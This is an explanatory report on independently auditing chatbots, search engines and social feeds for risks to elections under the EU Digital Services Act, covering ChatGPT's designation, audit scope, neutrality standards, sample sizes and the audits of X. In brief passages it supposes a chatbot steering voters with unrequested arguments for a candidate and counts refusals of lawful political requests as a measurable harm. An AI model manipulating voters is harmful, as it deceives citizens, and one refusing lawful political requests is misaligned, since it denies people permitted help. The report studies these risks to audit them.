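# Independent auditing of AI systems for risks to democratic processes

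## What an independent audit for democratic risk is and who must undergo one

An independent audit of an AI system, also called a third-party audit, is an examination against stated criteria by someone who neither built the system nor runs it. An audit for democratic risk examines the social media feeds, search engines and chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, through which citizens now get much of their political information. The auditor looks for ways the software could harm an election or the public debate around it. A chatbot might give voters the wrong registration deadline, or a feed might show one party's posts to far more people than another's without the company intending it. The European Union's Digital Services Act has required yearly outside audits of the largest online services since 2023. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought a chatbot under these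 rules for the first time.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024), which sets the rules for these audits, uses terms from accounting. Audit criteria are the standards against which the auditor assesses each legal duty. Audit evidence is any information behind the conclusions, from documents and databases to interviews and tests. The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Before choosing tests, the auditor estimates the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three parts. For a chatbot that answers election questions, inherent risk is the likelihood that such a service breaches its duties, given what it does and who uses it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch an error or omission in what it tells the auditor, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also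 misses it. The weaker the company's checks, the more testing the auditor has to do.

A company's own risk assessment covers many of the same issues as an independent audit, but the company decides what to assess and judges the results itself. Under EU law, auditors also examine that assessment. A benchmark is narrower, since it only scores a system's answers to a fixed set of questions, such as 500 questions about voting procedure. Someone still has to decide whether 92 percent correct is good enough when the other 8 percent includes wrong polling dates. In red-teaming, people attack a system to make it misbehave. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often an ordinary voter would encounter it. Auditors can use benchmarks and red-teaming as evidence, but they need criteria before they can draw conclusions from either.

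As a regulator, the Commission can demand documents and impose fines in an investigation, while an auditor works under a contract with the company and cannot impose penalties. The rulebook describes audits as only one of several sources regulators can draw on. Election officials use "audit" differently, to mean checking paper ballots after a vote to confirm the count. That check would not reveal that a chatbot had sent thousands of people to the wrong polling station.

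### Why nobody can simply read the rules

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees. In a typical design it gathers some hundreds of candidate posts, and a trained model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each one, reply to it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

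score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share)

Suppose a reply counts ten times as much as a like, ignoring shares. A calm post about pension reform with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insult aimed at a minister with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 6 percent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it ranks above the pension post. The formula has no term for ministers, parties or elections, so its political effect comes from the weight on replies and the habits of the users whose past behaviour trained the model.

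A large language model, the core of a chatbot, generates text one fragment at a time, using billions of numbers called parameters to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a large body of text, and further training on people's ratings pushes the model toward the kind of answer that raters preferred. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes the first stage as compressing patterns from much of the internet into parameters, after which nobody can attribute a piece of knowledge to a specific source. So if a model leans toward one party, the lean is spread across many parameters that also affect answers about cooking or chemistry, and no line of code contains it. The program also usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and one unbiased answer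 is little evidence that the model is unbiased.

Companies specify some of a system's behavior explicitly, through content filters, the weights in a feed's formula and the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Auditors should read these where they can get access, but they determine only part of what a voter sees. To assess the rest, auditors have to observe the system in use.

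How closely an auditor can examine a system depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and the values it computes internally.

### The yearly cycle of the Digital Services Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which are services designated by the Commission that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each goes through the same process every year.

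Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the Act's formal title, first requires the provider to identify and assess systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that arise from the design or use of its service. One category is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) give detailed advice on it. The provider must complete its first assessment by the day the extra rules begin to apply and repeat it at least once a year. It must also make an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, so a company that plans a major new function shortly before an election cannot leave the analysis until afterwards. Article 35 then requires the provider to take reasonable,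 proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, requires the company to undergo an outside audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers compliance with the Act's due diligence duties and any codes of conduct the company has signed. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the work. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations. The company then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or to justify why it will not. If the auditor could not examine something, the audit report must explain why.

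In the audit opinion, the auditor judges whether the company met its legal duties, including the duty to look for electoral risks diligently and respond to them reasonably. A service could therefore receive a positive opinion in a year when its feed did real damage to a campaign, if the company had looked carefully for risks and taken sensible precautions. Under the European Commission's rulebook, auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor itself. An auditor who finds the company compliant by those benchmarks, but has comments on the benchmarks themselves, should conclude "positive with comments".

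The same rulebook is more demanding about method, and it explicitly mentions chat functions built on large language models. The auditor first examines the company's internal controls. If these are weak, incomplete or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including analysis of digital records and tests of the system in simulated environments. Actual audits have lagged behind these rules. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes limited testing and a surprising reluctance among auditors to give opinions on recommender systems.

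Article 40 also lets researchers approved by regulators request a platform's non-public data. The company neither hires nor pays these researchers, so they provide a partial check on both the auditor and the company.

Finally, Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the company's risk assessment, mitigation measures and response to the auditor's recommendations. According to the European Commission, this is meant to let the public compare the company's account with the auditor's. Companies may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but they must visibly mark each removal and justify it to the regulators, who receive the full text.

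The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the extra rules applied to them from August of that year. The first audit reports were not due until a year later, between 28 August and 4 September 2024.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Lorente and Gardhouse report that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that the figure was 159.1 million by the time of the designation, more than three times the designation threshold.

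OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. By then, as the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets out, it must be assessing and mitigating systemic risks, with electoral processes among those named. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists the other new duties:

- yearly independent audits
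- access to internal data for vetted researchers
- at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user
- a public repository of advertisements
- content moderation reports twice a year

Fines can reach 6 percent of global annual revenue. The Commission supervises compliance together with the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI has its EU establishment in Ireland.

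The first audit comes later, because under the European Commission's rulebook the audited period starts four months after notification and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. The first report on ChatGPT would therefore be due in about January 2028 and published in about April 2028. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, so the public may not learn how the auditor judged OpenAI's precautions until about a year after that election. OpenAI's first risk assessment may never be published, because the Commission reads the publication duty as starting only with the first audit and merely encourages companies to release the assessment from the year before.

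### What a law about ranked lists leaves open

Much about the designation was still unclear in the days after it. In *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) pointed out that the Commission had published only a brief statement, not the decision itself. He considers the classification reasonable. But lawmakers designed the Act for services that distribute other people's content. Search engines already fit it awkwardly, and chatbots fit it less well because they also create content.

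The largest uncertainty is whether the Act covers conversation without a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays reporting by Politico that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. If that is right, auditors might have no mandate to examine the conversations in which a chatbot could do most to sway a voter.

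One of two ways around this is to count ChatGPT as a search engine even when it answers from memory, as Lorente and Gardhouse argued before the designation. But the Act counts a search engine's users by their exposure to "indexed" information, and a language model has no index in the ordinary sense. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that drawing a fact out of a model's parameters does the same job as looking it up, and they cite research suggesting that models store many factual relations in a fairly regular form. This argument may be enough for counting users, but it helps an auditor less, because an answer from memory doesn't lead to a page the auditor can check, as an index entry does.

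Vermeulen and Lemoine instead rely on Article 34, which requires the provider to assess its service "and its related systems". They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, and add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Their own example of Snapchat counts against this view, because the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its messaging. The "related systems" argument still seems the stronger of the two, since it does not require a strained reading of "indexed" and Article 34 also covers risks from how people use a service.

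For an auditor, the boundary can fall in the middle of a conversation. ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some queries and not others, and it did so for 46 percent of queries according to a 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. In what looks to her like one continuous exchange, a voter may ask who is standing in her district, which triggers a search, and then ask which candidate would do most for tenants, which may not.

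Other provisions assume that a system returns a ranked list of results. An auditor of a conventional search engine can record how high each party's website ranks. A chatbot selects sources and blends them into one answer, which Olaizola Rosenblat observes makes it much less obvious what the system put first. Lorente and Gardhouse think the single answer is itself a democratic risk because it discourages people from comparing sources and checking claims. They base this on the product's design and did not measure its effects on voters.

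The duty to offer an option without profiling is similarly hard to apply. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of past sessions might satisfy it. But within a single session a user may reveal her job, location and political leanings, and the chatbot will use them in its later answers. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations beside which they want to appear. Publishing those hints would show whether any advertiser had asked to appear beside sensitive conversations, but Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may contest any duty to disclose them.

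### The AI Act and American state laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems largely by their intended use. Any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, counts as high-risk. Tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for campaign logistics, are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. In this category, they certify their own conformity without an outside body. A general chatbot not intended to sway votes would seem to fall outside the category, whatever its actual effect. Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed deferring them to December 2027 at the latest.

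Makers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. All must document their models, though open-source releases can face fewer documentation requirements. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The testing may be internal or external, so an outside audit is optional here too.

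The main American state laws on advanced AI rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports. Both laws target catastrophes such as mass casualties rather than risks to elections. A separate California law from 2024 requires political committees to label advertisements that they made or substantially altered with AI. The best-known American rule requiring an outside audit of an algorithm is New York City's, under which employers need a yearly independent bias audit of the automated tools they use to screen job applicants.

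## Deciding what the audit covers and what counts as harm

New York City's rules require auditors of hiring software to calculate how often it selects applicants of each sex and ethnic group. The Digital Services Act has no such formula for "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the Act's list of risks as broad and ambiguous, and an auditor could read this one as covering almost anything. Because the law leaves this open, the audit scope has to specify which systems, risks, places, languages and dates the audit covers.

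One testable question is whether the free German-language version of a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for requesting a postal vote in more than 1% of its answers during the four weeks before polling day. The question specifies a system, a harm, a language, a period and a standard, and changing any of them could change the result.

Someone also has to decide what needs protecting from harm. *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* (Loi, 2023) begins with what is valuable in a democracy, including free speech and media pluralism, before turning to risk. Auditors who skip that step tend to measure whatever is easiest to count.

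### Systems and harms

The evidence available to an auditor depends on the system. An auditor can question a chatbot and grade its answers, but can only record what a feed shows to particular users. Ads leave a public record because the largest services must keep repositories of them. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that the Commission is collecting evidence for guidelines meant to make those repositories effective. Most major social networks ban political ads, so an audit there would measure how many get through anyway. An auditor can also ask an image generator for a fake photograph of a candidate and check whether the system refuses or labels it. Tools used to run elections, such as software that matches signatures on postal ballots, belong to election authorities, so a platform audit will not cover them. An audit of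 these tools would naturally compare their results with the decisions of trained officials.

Large services combine several of these systems. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, a toolkit for assessing risks to fundamental rights, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) treat a platform as a collection of subsystems. They suggest assessing each one before considering how the risks interact. If a generator makes a fake photograph and the feed spreads it, an audit of the generator alone will miss most of the damage.

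Wrong voting information is the easiest harm to test for because the electoral authority publishes the right answer. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections online, found inaccurate electoral information when it audited chatbots during the German federal election. To test for unequal treatment, an auditor has to compare how the system treats different parties. Amplification means more reach than some alternative would give, so the auditor has to state that alternative, such as the same user's feed in date order.

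"Manipulation" can mean that outsiders deceive a system with fake accounts, or that the system itself steers voters, for instance if a chatbot adds an argument for one candidate that nobody requested. The scope should specify which meaning applies.

Suppression of lawful speech is the harm an audit is most likely to overlook. In *Why Freedom of Expression Must Be the Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, proposes measuring it through moderation error rates and the outcomes of users' appeals. An audit that counted only false posts would reward a company for deleting too much, since a stricter filter catches more lawful posts along with more falsehoods.

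The fullest list of harms comes from Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Beyond Disinformation*. They name at least 13 threats to civic discourse, in four groups:

- threats to inclusive and pluralistic debate, such as a lack of diversity
- threats to respect for differences, such as incivility, echo chambers and polarisation
- threats to a factual debate, such as deepfakes, news avoidance and distrust of the media
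- threats to participation, such as shadow banning (hiding posts without telling the author) and organised campaigns against civil society groups

They add six risks specific to elections, including false information about voting, asymmetric amplification of rival candidates and laxer rules for prominent politicians. Auditors can use some items on the list as they are, but not distrust of governments, which has many causes outside any feed. No auditor could say what share of that distrust one platform produced. The list works better as a prompt for choosing a scope than as a set of audit criteria.

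### People, languages and dates

Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that the auditor identify the affected people before settling the rest of the scope. In their example, the auditor starts with the risks to LGBTQ+ politicians during a campaign and then chooses which subsystems to examine. This is good advice because an average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a chatbot answers voting questions correctly 98 percent of the time in the majority language and 80 percent of the time in a language that 5 percent of voters use. Its overall accuracy is 97.1 percent, even though one in five answers in the minority language is wrong.

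The toolkit also recommends setting an explicit materiality threshold, the size of error or deviation beyond which the auditor's conclusion would change, for each category of risk. It recommends separate thresholds for vulnerable groups where relevant. The toolkit has been tested only in three expert workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 participants, so it is not known how well it would work in a real audit.

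The European Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend that safeguards be working one to six months before an electoral period and for at least a month afterwards. They cover national and European elections, as well as regional and local votes or referendums when a risk assessment finds a danger there. They also recommend moderators who know the local language. An auditor can use the same limits, but should record the software version on every test day, since a company can replace the model behind a chatbot during a campaign.

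### Narrow or wide

The main dispute is whether the audit should cover only false content and foreign interference around an election, or also how a product's design shapes public debate all year.

Reich and Calabrese argue for the wide scope because they regard elections as a special case of civic discourse. In their view, a company that neglects public debate for years cannot repair it in the last few weeks before a vote. A banner with the polling date will not undo the effects of a feed that has promoted insults since the previous election. Liberties, the Berlin civil liberties group where Reich works, asked the Commission in 2024 to cover such year-round risks in its guidelines.

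An audit limited to foreign interference also leaves out the influence of a platform's owner, whatever period it covers. After monitoring six national elections in the EU between 2023 and 2025, Democracy Reporting International described X as a network that its owner used as a campaign platform.

#### How the companies have drawn the line

Companies have mostly chosen the narrow reading in their own risk assessments. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy support organisations, examined the reports published in November 2025 in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They applied four benchmarks:

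- Design risks: does the company examine its own ranking, its pursuit of engagement and its payments to creators as possible sources of harm, and does it offer evidence?
- Breadth: does it consider civic discourse all year, including minority voices, polarisation and wrongful removal of posts?
- Measurable mitigation: does it give starting figures, outcome measures and reasons for choosing one measure over another?
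- Governance: does it say who does the work in the EU, and can it show that outside advice changed anything?

| Company | Design risks | Breadth | Measurable mitigation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
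| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

The scale has five steps, from "very weak" to "very strong", and no company scored above the middle one. In their reports, the companies mainly blame "bad actors" and present their platforms as neutral infrastructure that such people misuse. They list many countermeasures but no outcome measures, such as how much the feed amplifies civic content or how varied a user's exposure is. LinkedIn considered whether its design might worsen harm but largely concluded that its professional character reduces the risk. TikTok described its recommender system more clearly than before but disclosed no negative findings.

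Little had changed in a year. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), a study of the first published reports, found that Facebook's assessment covered 19 problem areas and 122 distinct risks but gave no figures that would let an outsider judge the remedies. X had scored its risks numerically without showing how its countermeasures lowered them.

Both organisations campaign for the wide scope, and the breadth benchmark marks a company down simply for preferring the narrow one. They also graded documents rather than the systems, and they give no rule for telling "weak" from "limited". The finding on outcome measures is much harder to dismiss, because any reader can check whether a report contains a starting figure, and supporters of the narrow scope need that figure just as much.

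#### The case for staying narrow

The law professor Alexander Peukert made this case in Verfassungsblog's *Risky Recommendations* (2024), a response to the draft of the Commission's first election guidelines. The draft did not define "electoral processes", "systemic risks" or "disinformation". Peukert wanted to delete its advice on promoting trustworthy information outside election times, because this went beyond protecting any particular election. In place of it he proposed tiers. Companies would always identify risks and provide labels and similar transparency measures, but would moderate content only after identifying a campaign that could affect a specific election as a whole, and would remove posts only as a last resort. This would suit an auditor rather well, since each tier has a trigger whose use can be checked. (Peukert also argued that chatbots fall outside the Act, a view the Commission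 evidently did not share when it designated ChatGPT.)

Another objection concerns who ends up judging speech. IIEA's *The Digital Services Act* warns that the law leaves companies and the Commission to decide whether information meets vague criteria such as "negative effects on civic discourse". In *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk*, Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023) criticise a 2023 Commission report on Russian disinformation for counting anything published by a Kremlin-aligned source as a potential systemic risk, even if the source had no tie to the Russian state. The content it treated as problematic included claims that Europe would run out of gas that winter, a forecast that anyone could lawfully post. An auditor who adopted that definition would be judging lawful opinions. Critics on the right in Europe and the United States already call the Act a "censorship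 law", as HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026) describes, and such an audit would give them a strong example.

But that report was about foreign interference, which is central to the narrow scope, and it still judged lawful opinion. It did so because its criteria depended on what a post said and whose views it resembled. A year-round audit can test whether a feed gives extra reach to posts that attract angry replies, whichever party wrote them, without judging anyone's politics.

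Regulators seem to be paying more attention to how systems are designed. According to eucrim, a report by the EU's board of national digital regulators emphasises that systemic risks concern design and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). That case is not about elections, but it treats the feed's design as the source of risk.

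The most defensible scope therefore covers the system's design broadly but its content only narrowly. The auditor judges whether statements are true only where an official or documentary answer exists, as with a voting deadline or a party's published programme. For everything else, the auditor examines how the system treats comparable people, parties or posts. This leaves some of the wide scope's concerns untested, especially pluralism, because nobody has agreed how much of it a feed should contain.

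### What the draft election guidelines would let an auditor check

On 10 November 2026 the European Commission published draft revised election guidelines under the Digital Services Act and took comments until 23 November. The revision draws on two years of experience with the Act, according to the Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* sets out five main changes, covering foreign interference, recommender systems, AI-generated content, the protection of candidates and accountability. Three of the proposals are specific enough to audit.

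Platforms should test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election. An auditor can ask for the date, method and results of each test and repeat it. But the company chooses which attack to simulate, and a trial with ten fake accounts in one language would arguably meet the requirement. The audit's scope should therefore specify how large the simulated attack must be and how much extra reach it must gain for the platform to fail.

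Platforms should also keep a record of changes to their recommender systems in the six months before a vote. The auditor can compare this record with the software's version history and report anything missing. Governments sometimes call elections at a few weeks' notice, so a company would have to keep the record all the time to be sure of complying. The rule would therefore also produce the year-round evidence that supporters of the wide scope want. A precedent comes from the German election of 2025, when some people claimed that X's owner, Elon Musk, might adjust the algorithm in favour of the AfD party. According to Democracy Reporting International, the Commission ordered X to preserve documents on algorithm changes from 17 January to the end of that year. Such a record shows what engineers changed, but the auditor still needs measurements of reach before and after a change to learn whether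 it favoured anyone.

Finally, under the draft, platforms would have 30 days after each election to report to the Commission and national authorities on what they did about the risks, and would also release a public version. It is easy to check whether a report was submitted on time, but a punctual report could still omit every outcome measure that Liberties and its partner found missing.

Several other proposals need measurable definitions before an auditor can test them. One is that platforms should remove illegal deepfakes of candidates "fast", which could mean within an hour or within a week. Another is that platforms should spot "suspicious trends" before they go viral, without defining "suspicious" or "viral". An auditor can more easily check whether labels on deepfakes survive sharing, by posting a labelled image and resharing it. If candidates get a dedicated channel for reporting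 threats, the auditor can compare response times by party.

These are proposed guidelines, so a company that departs from them has not automatically broken the law. The auditor would have to ask what the company did instead and whether that worked. The Commission describes the draft as content-neutral and says it is not asking anyone to delete lawful content.

### Rival baselines for political neutrality

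Most claims that a system is politically biased rely on a standard of neutrality that the critic has not stated. Three standards are common, and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

Equal treatment can mean equal rules or equal results. Under equal rules, a moderator or chatbot handles the same request identically whichever party it concerns, and the auditor tests this by changing only the party's name. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines come close to this by recommending that platforms show that moderation does not affect "the equality of candidates". Liberties similarly opposes preferential treatment for high-profile politicians. Equal results would mean giving every party the same reach, which would be odd in a feed where one party has 500,000 followers and another has 300.

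A standard proportional to votes allows bigger parties more attention. German law similarly lets authorities scale public services for parties to past election results, with a guaranteed minimum for parties that have a parliamentary group. But a vote-based standard protects whoever won last time, and a party founded since the last election has a baseline of zero. Using opinion polls instead would make the standard change every week.

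Suppose three parties won 60, 30 and 10 percent of the vote, and a feed gives their posts 45, 35 and 20 percent of the views. The smallest party gets 40 percent fewer views than it would if views were split equally, but twice as many as it would if they were split in proportion to votes. Both calculations are correct, and someone could publish either as evidence that the feed is biased.

Fidelity to party positions is a standard for systems that describe politics, mainly chatbots. The auditor compares what the chatbot says about a party with the party's manifesto, or with its answers in a voting advice tool such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much attention each party deserves. This standard can still miss bias, because a chatbot might accurately describe one party's most popular policy and its rival's least popular one, so the auditor should choose the topics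 beforehand. Manifestos also contain false claims. If a chatbot reports such a claim and then corrects it, the auditor should score the two separately.

For a chatbot, fidelity combined with equal rules seems the best choice. Neither works for a feed's overall distribution of views, where it is better for the auditor to publish how the figures compare with both equal shares and vote shares than to choose one as the pass mark. The law does not settle which comparison is right. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out that platforms have no duty under the Act to give candidates balanced reach. A lopsided feed alone therefore does not breach the Act, but the auditor can ask whether the company measured the imbalance and assessed it as a risk.

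### A one-page scope for a chatbot

In a hypothetical country with six parliamentary parties and two official languages, auditors test a chatbot around a general election. The audit covers the chatbot's free and paid versions, with web search on and off, in both languages. The test questions come from three kinds of voter: a first-time voter, a citizen living abroad and a speaker of the minority language. Testing runs weekly from six months before polling day until one month after it, and daily in the final two weeks before the vote. The audit excludes image generation, advertising and whether the answers change anyone's vote.

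The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Vague phrase | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate voting information" | Share of answers with an error that could cost someone a vote, checked against the electoral authority | Below 1 percent in each language |
| "Reliable sources" | Share of cited pages that support the sentence citing them | At least 95 percent |
| "Fair to all parties" | Refusal rate when only the party's name changes | No gap above 5 percentage points |
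| "Represents parties faithfully" | Share of statements on 30 fixed topics that match the party's programme | At least 90 percent for each party, with no gap above 5 points |
| "Does not manipulate voters" | Share of neutral questions that draw an unrequested voting recommendation | Below 1 percent |
| "Respects lawful speech" | Share of lawful political requests refused, such as drafting a criticism of a minister | At most 5 percent |
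| "Corrects errors promptly" | Time from the auditor's report of a wrong answer to its correction | 48 hours, or 12 in the final week |

Each threshold requires a minimum amount of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of answers contain serious errors, the auditor needs 299 randomly sampled answers with no serious errors, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. If one serious error turns up, the required sample rises to 473. A limit of 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 answers with no serious errors in each language. But if two million people each ask one question about how to vote, an error rate of 1 percent means 20,000 wrong answers. The 1 percent limit is a compromise between what voters need and what the auditor can feasibly test.

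Detecting gaps in accuracy between parties takes a larger sample. If the chatbot describes one party correctly 90 percent of the time and another 85 percent, the auditor needs about 680 answers per party for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For six parties, that is roughly 4,100 answers.

The auditor cannot impose these numbers, because the rulebook bases audit criteria on the company's own benchmarks. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend that companies set performance metrics for the factual accuracy of answers on electoral content. If a company's metric allows errors in 5 percent of answers, an auditor who objects should say so in the comments. The auditor and the company should agree on the table before testing starts, since anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose it to produce either verdict.

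## Choosing the auditor and protecting its independence

The company that negotiates those thresholds also chooses and pays the auditor. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act sets some limits on the influence this gives the company. The audit firm may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill for the job. The audited company itself is responsible for checking the auditor's capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

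### Who can audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields from nursing homes to organic food. They warn that when a company picks and pays its auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning an audit the company carries out on itself. The Act avoids part of this problem by fixing most of the scope and guaranteeing access. Other kinds of auditor have more freedom, usually because they work without an invitation.

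| Auditor | Who picks it | Who pays | Expertise | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | The audited company | The audited company | Records, internal controls, sampling | A report that the company releases, with redactions |
| Specialist evaluator | The audited company | The audited company | Machine learning, security, regulation | The same under the Act; in voluntary audits, what the contract allows |
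| Academics and civil society | Themselves | Universities, grants, donors | Measurement, local politics and languages | Whatever they can lawfully collect |
| Journalists | Themselves | Their outlets | Investigation, inside sources | Whatever media law allows |
| Public body | The law | Taxpayers or industry fees | Legal powers; technical skill varies | Its findings, minus confidential material |

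Three accounting firms, Ernst & Young (EY), Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Act. Such firms are good at checking whether a company followed its own procedures and kept the records to prove it. BDO, another accounting firm, describes its team in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* as chartered accountants and certified information systems auditors, with some experience in data science and privacy. It lists no expertise in elections and consulted no third parties. An accountant in London can confirm that X wrote a risk assessment before a Romanian election, but would need local help to judge whether X had missed the main source of false claims. *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, a response to the draft audit rules by the German think tank SNV, recommended at least encouraging auditors to consult civil society, affected groups and independent experts.

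Specialist evaluators can bring more technical skill, but a contract can restrict them just as much. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, controlled the scope of an audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the result.

Academics, civil society groups and journalists choose their own questions, and they have exposed many of the best-known failures of algorithms. But they rarely get inside access, and companies can threaten to sue them.

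Public bodies can compel a company to hand over evidence, but they also miss things. NIST, the American standards institute, tested facial recognition for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups, until outside researchers published an audit that did. Public bodies can also be secretive. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not individually examined X's risk assessment report before refusing to release it. In an election, a public auditor may also answer indirectly to politicians who are on the ballot.

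### X and its two auditors

In December 2023 the European Commission opened an investigation of X, partly into whether it had met its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI Consulting, a specialist firm, began auditing X in March 2024 with a team that included former regulators and a machine learning expert. X published the audit report, dated 27 August 2024, as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024).

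FTI gave a negative overall opinion and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It told X to carry out a full risk assessment of each recommender system and to add manipulation of the service to its overall assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated this policy purely as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

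To judge whether its safeguards worked, X counted the rule-breaking posts that users reported after its own systems had missed them. FTI found no other measure. A false claim about a candidate that users believed, and therefore never reported, would not appear in that count. FTI's evidence had gaps as well, because X treated some material as commercially or legally privileged. X also cited a separate assessment of data-related risks that it never produced, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

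X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). The company had made some small repairs, such as fixing its contact page in seven languages. It refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk and said it would await the Commission's decision. It argued that the meaning of the systemic-risk duties was still uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with that decision. Since X gave a justification, as the Act requires, its refusal was not obviously a breach.

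X then hired BDO, which agreed its terms in March 2025. In its report that September, BDO neither tested nor gave a conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on systemic risk. It nevertheless answered "Yes" to the standard question of whether its report assessed compliance with all applicable duties. BDO wrote that its overall conclusion would have been "Positive with comments" without the investigations. X (2025) repeated that statement in its next implementation report, in which it had no recommendations to carry out.

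In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. EU Reporter lists the breaches as deceptive blue checkmarks, a deficient advertising repository and inadequate access to public data for researchers. BDO had withheld its conclusion on all three. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and data access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

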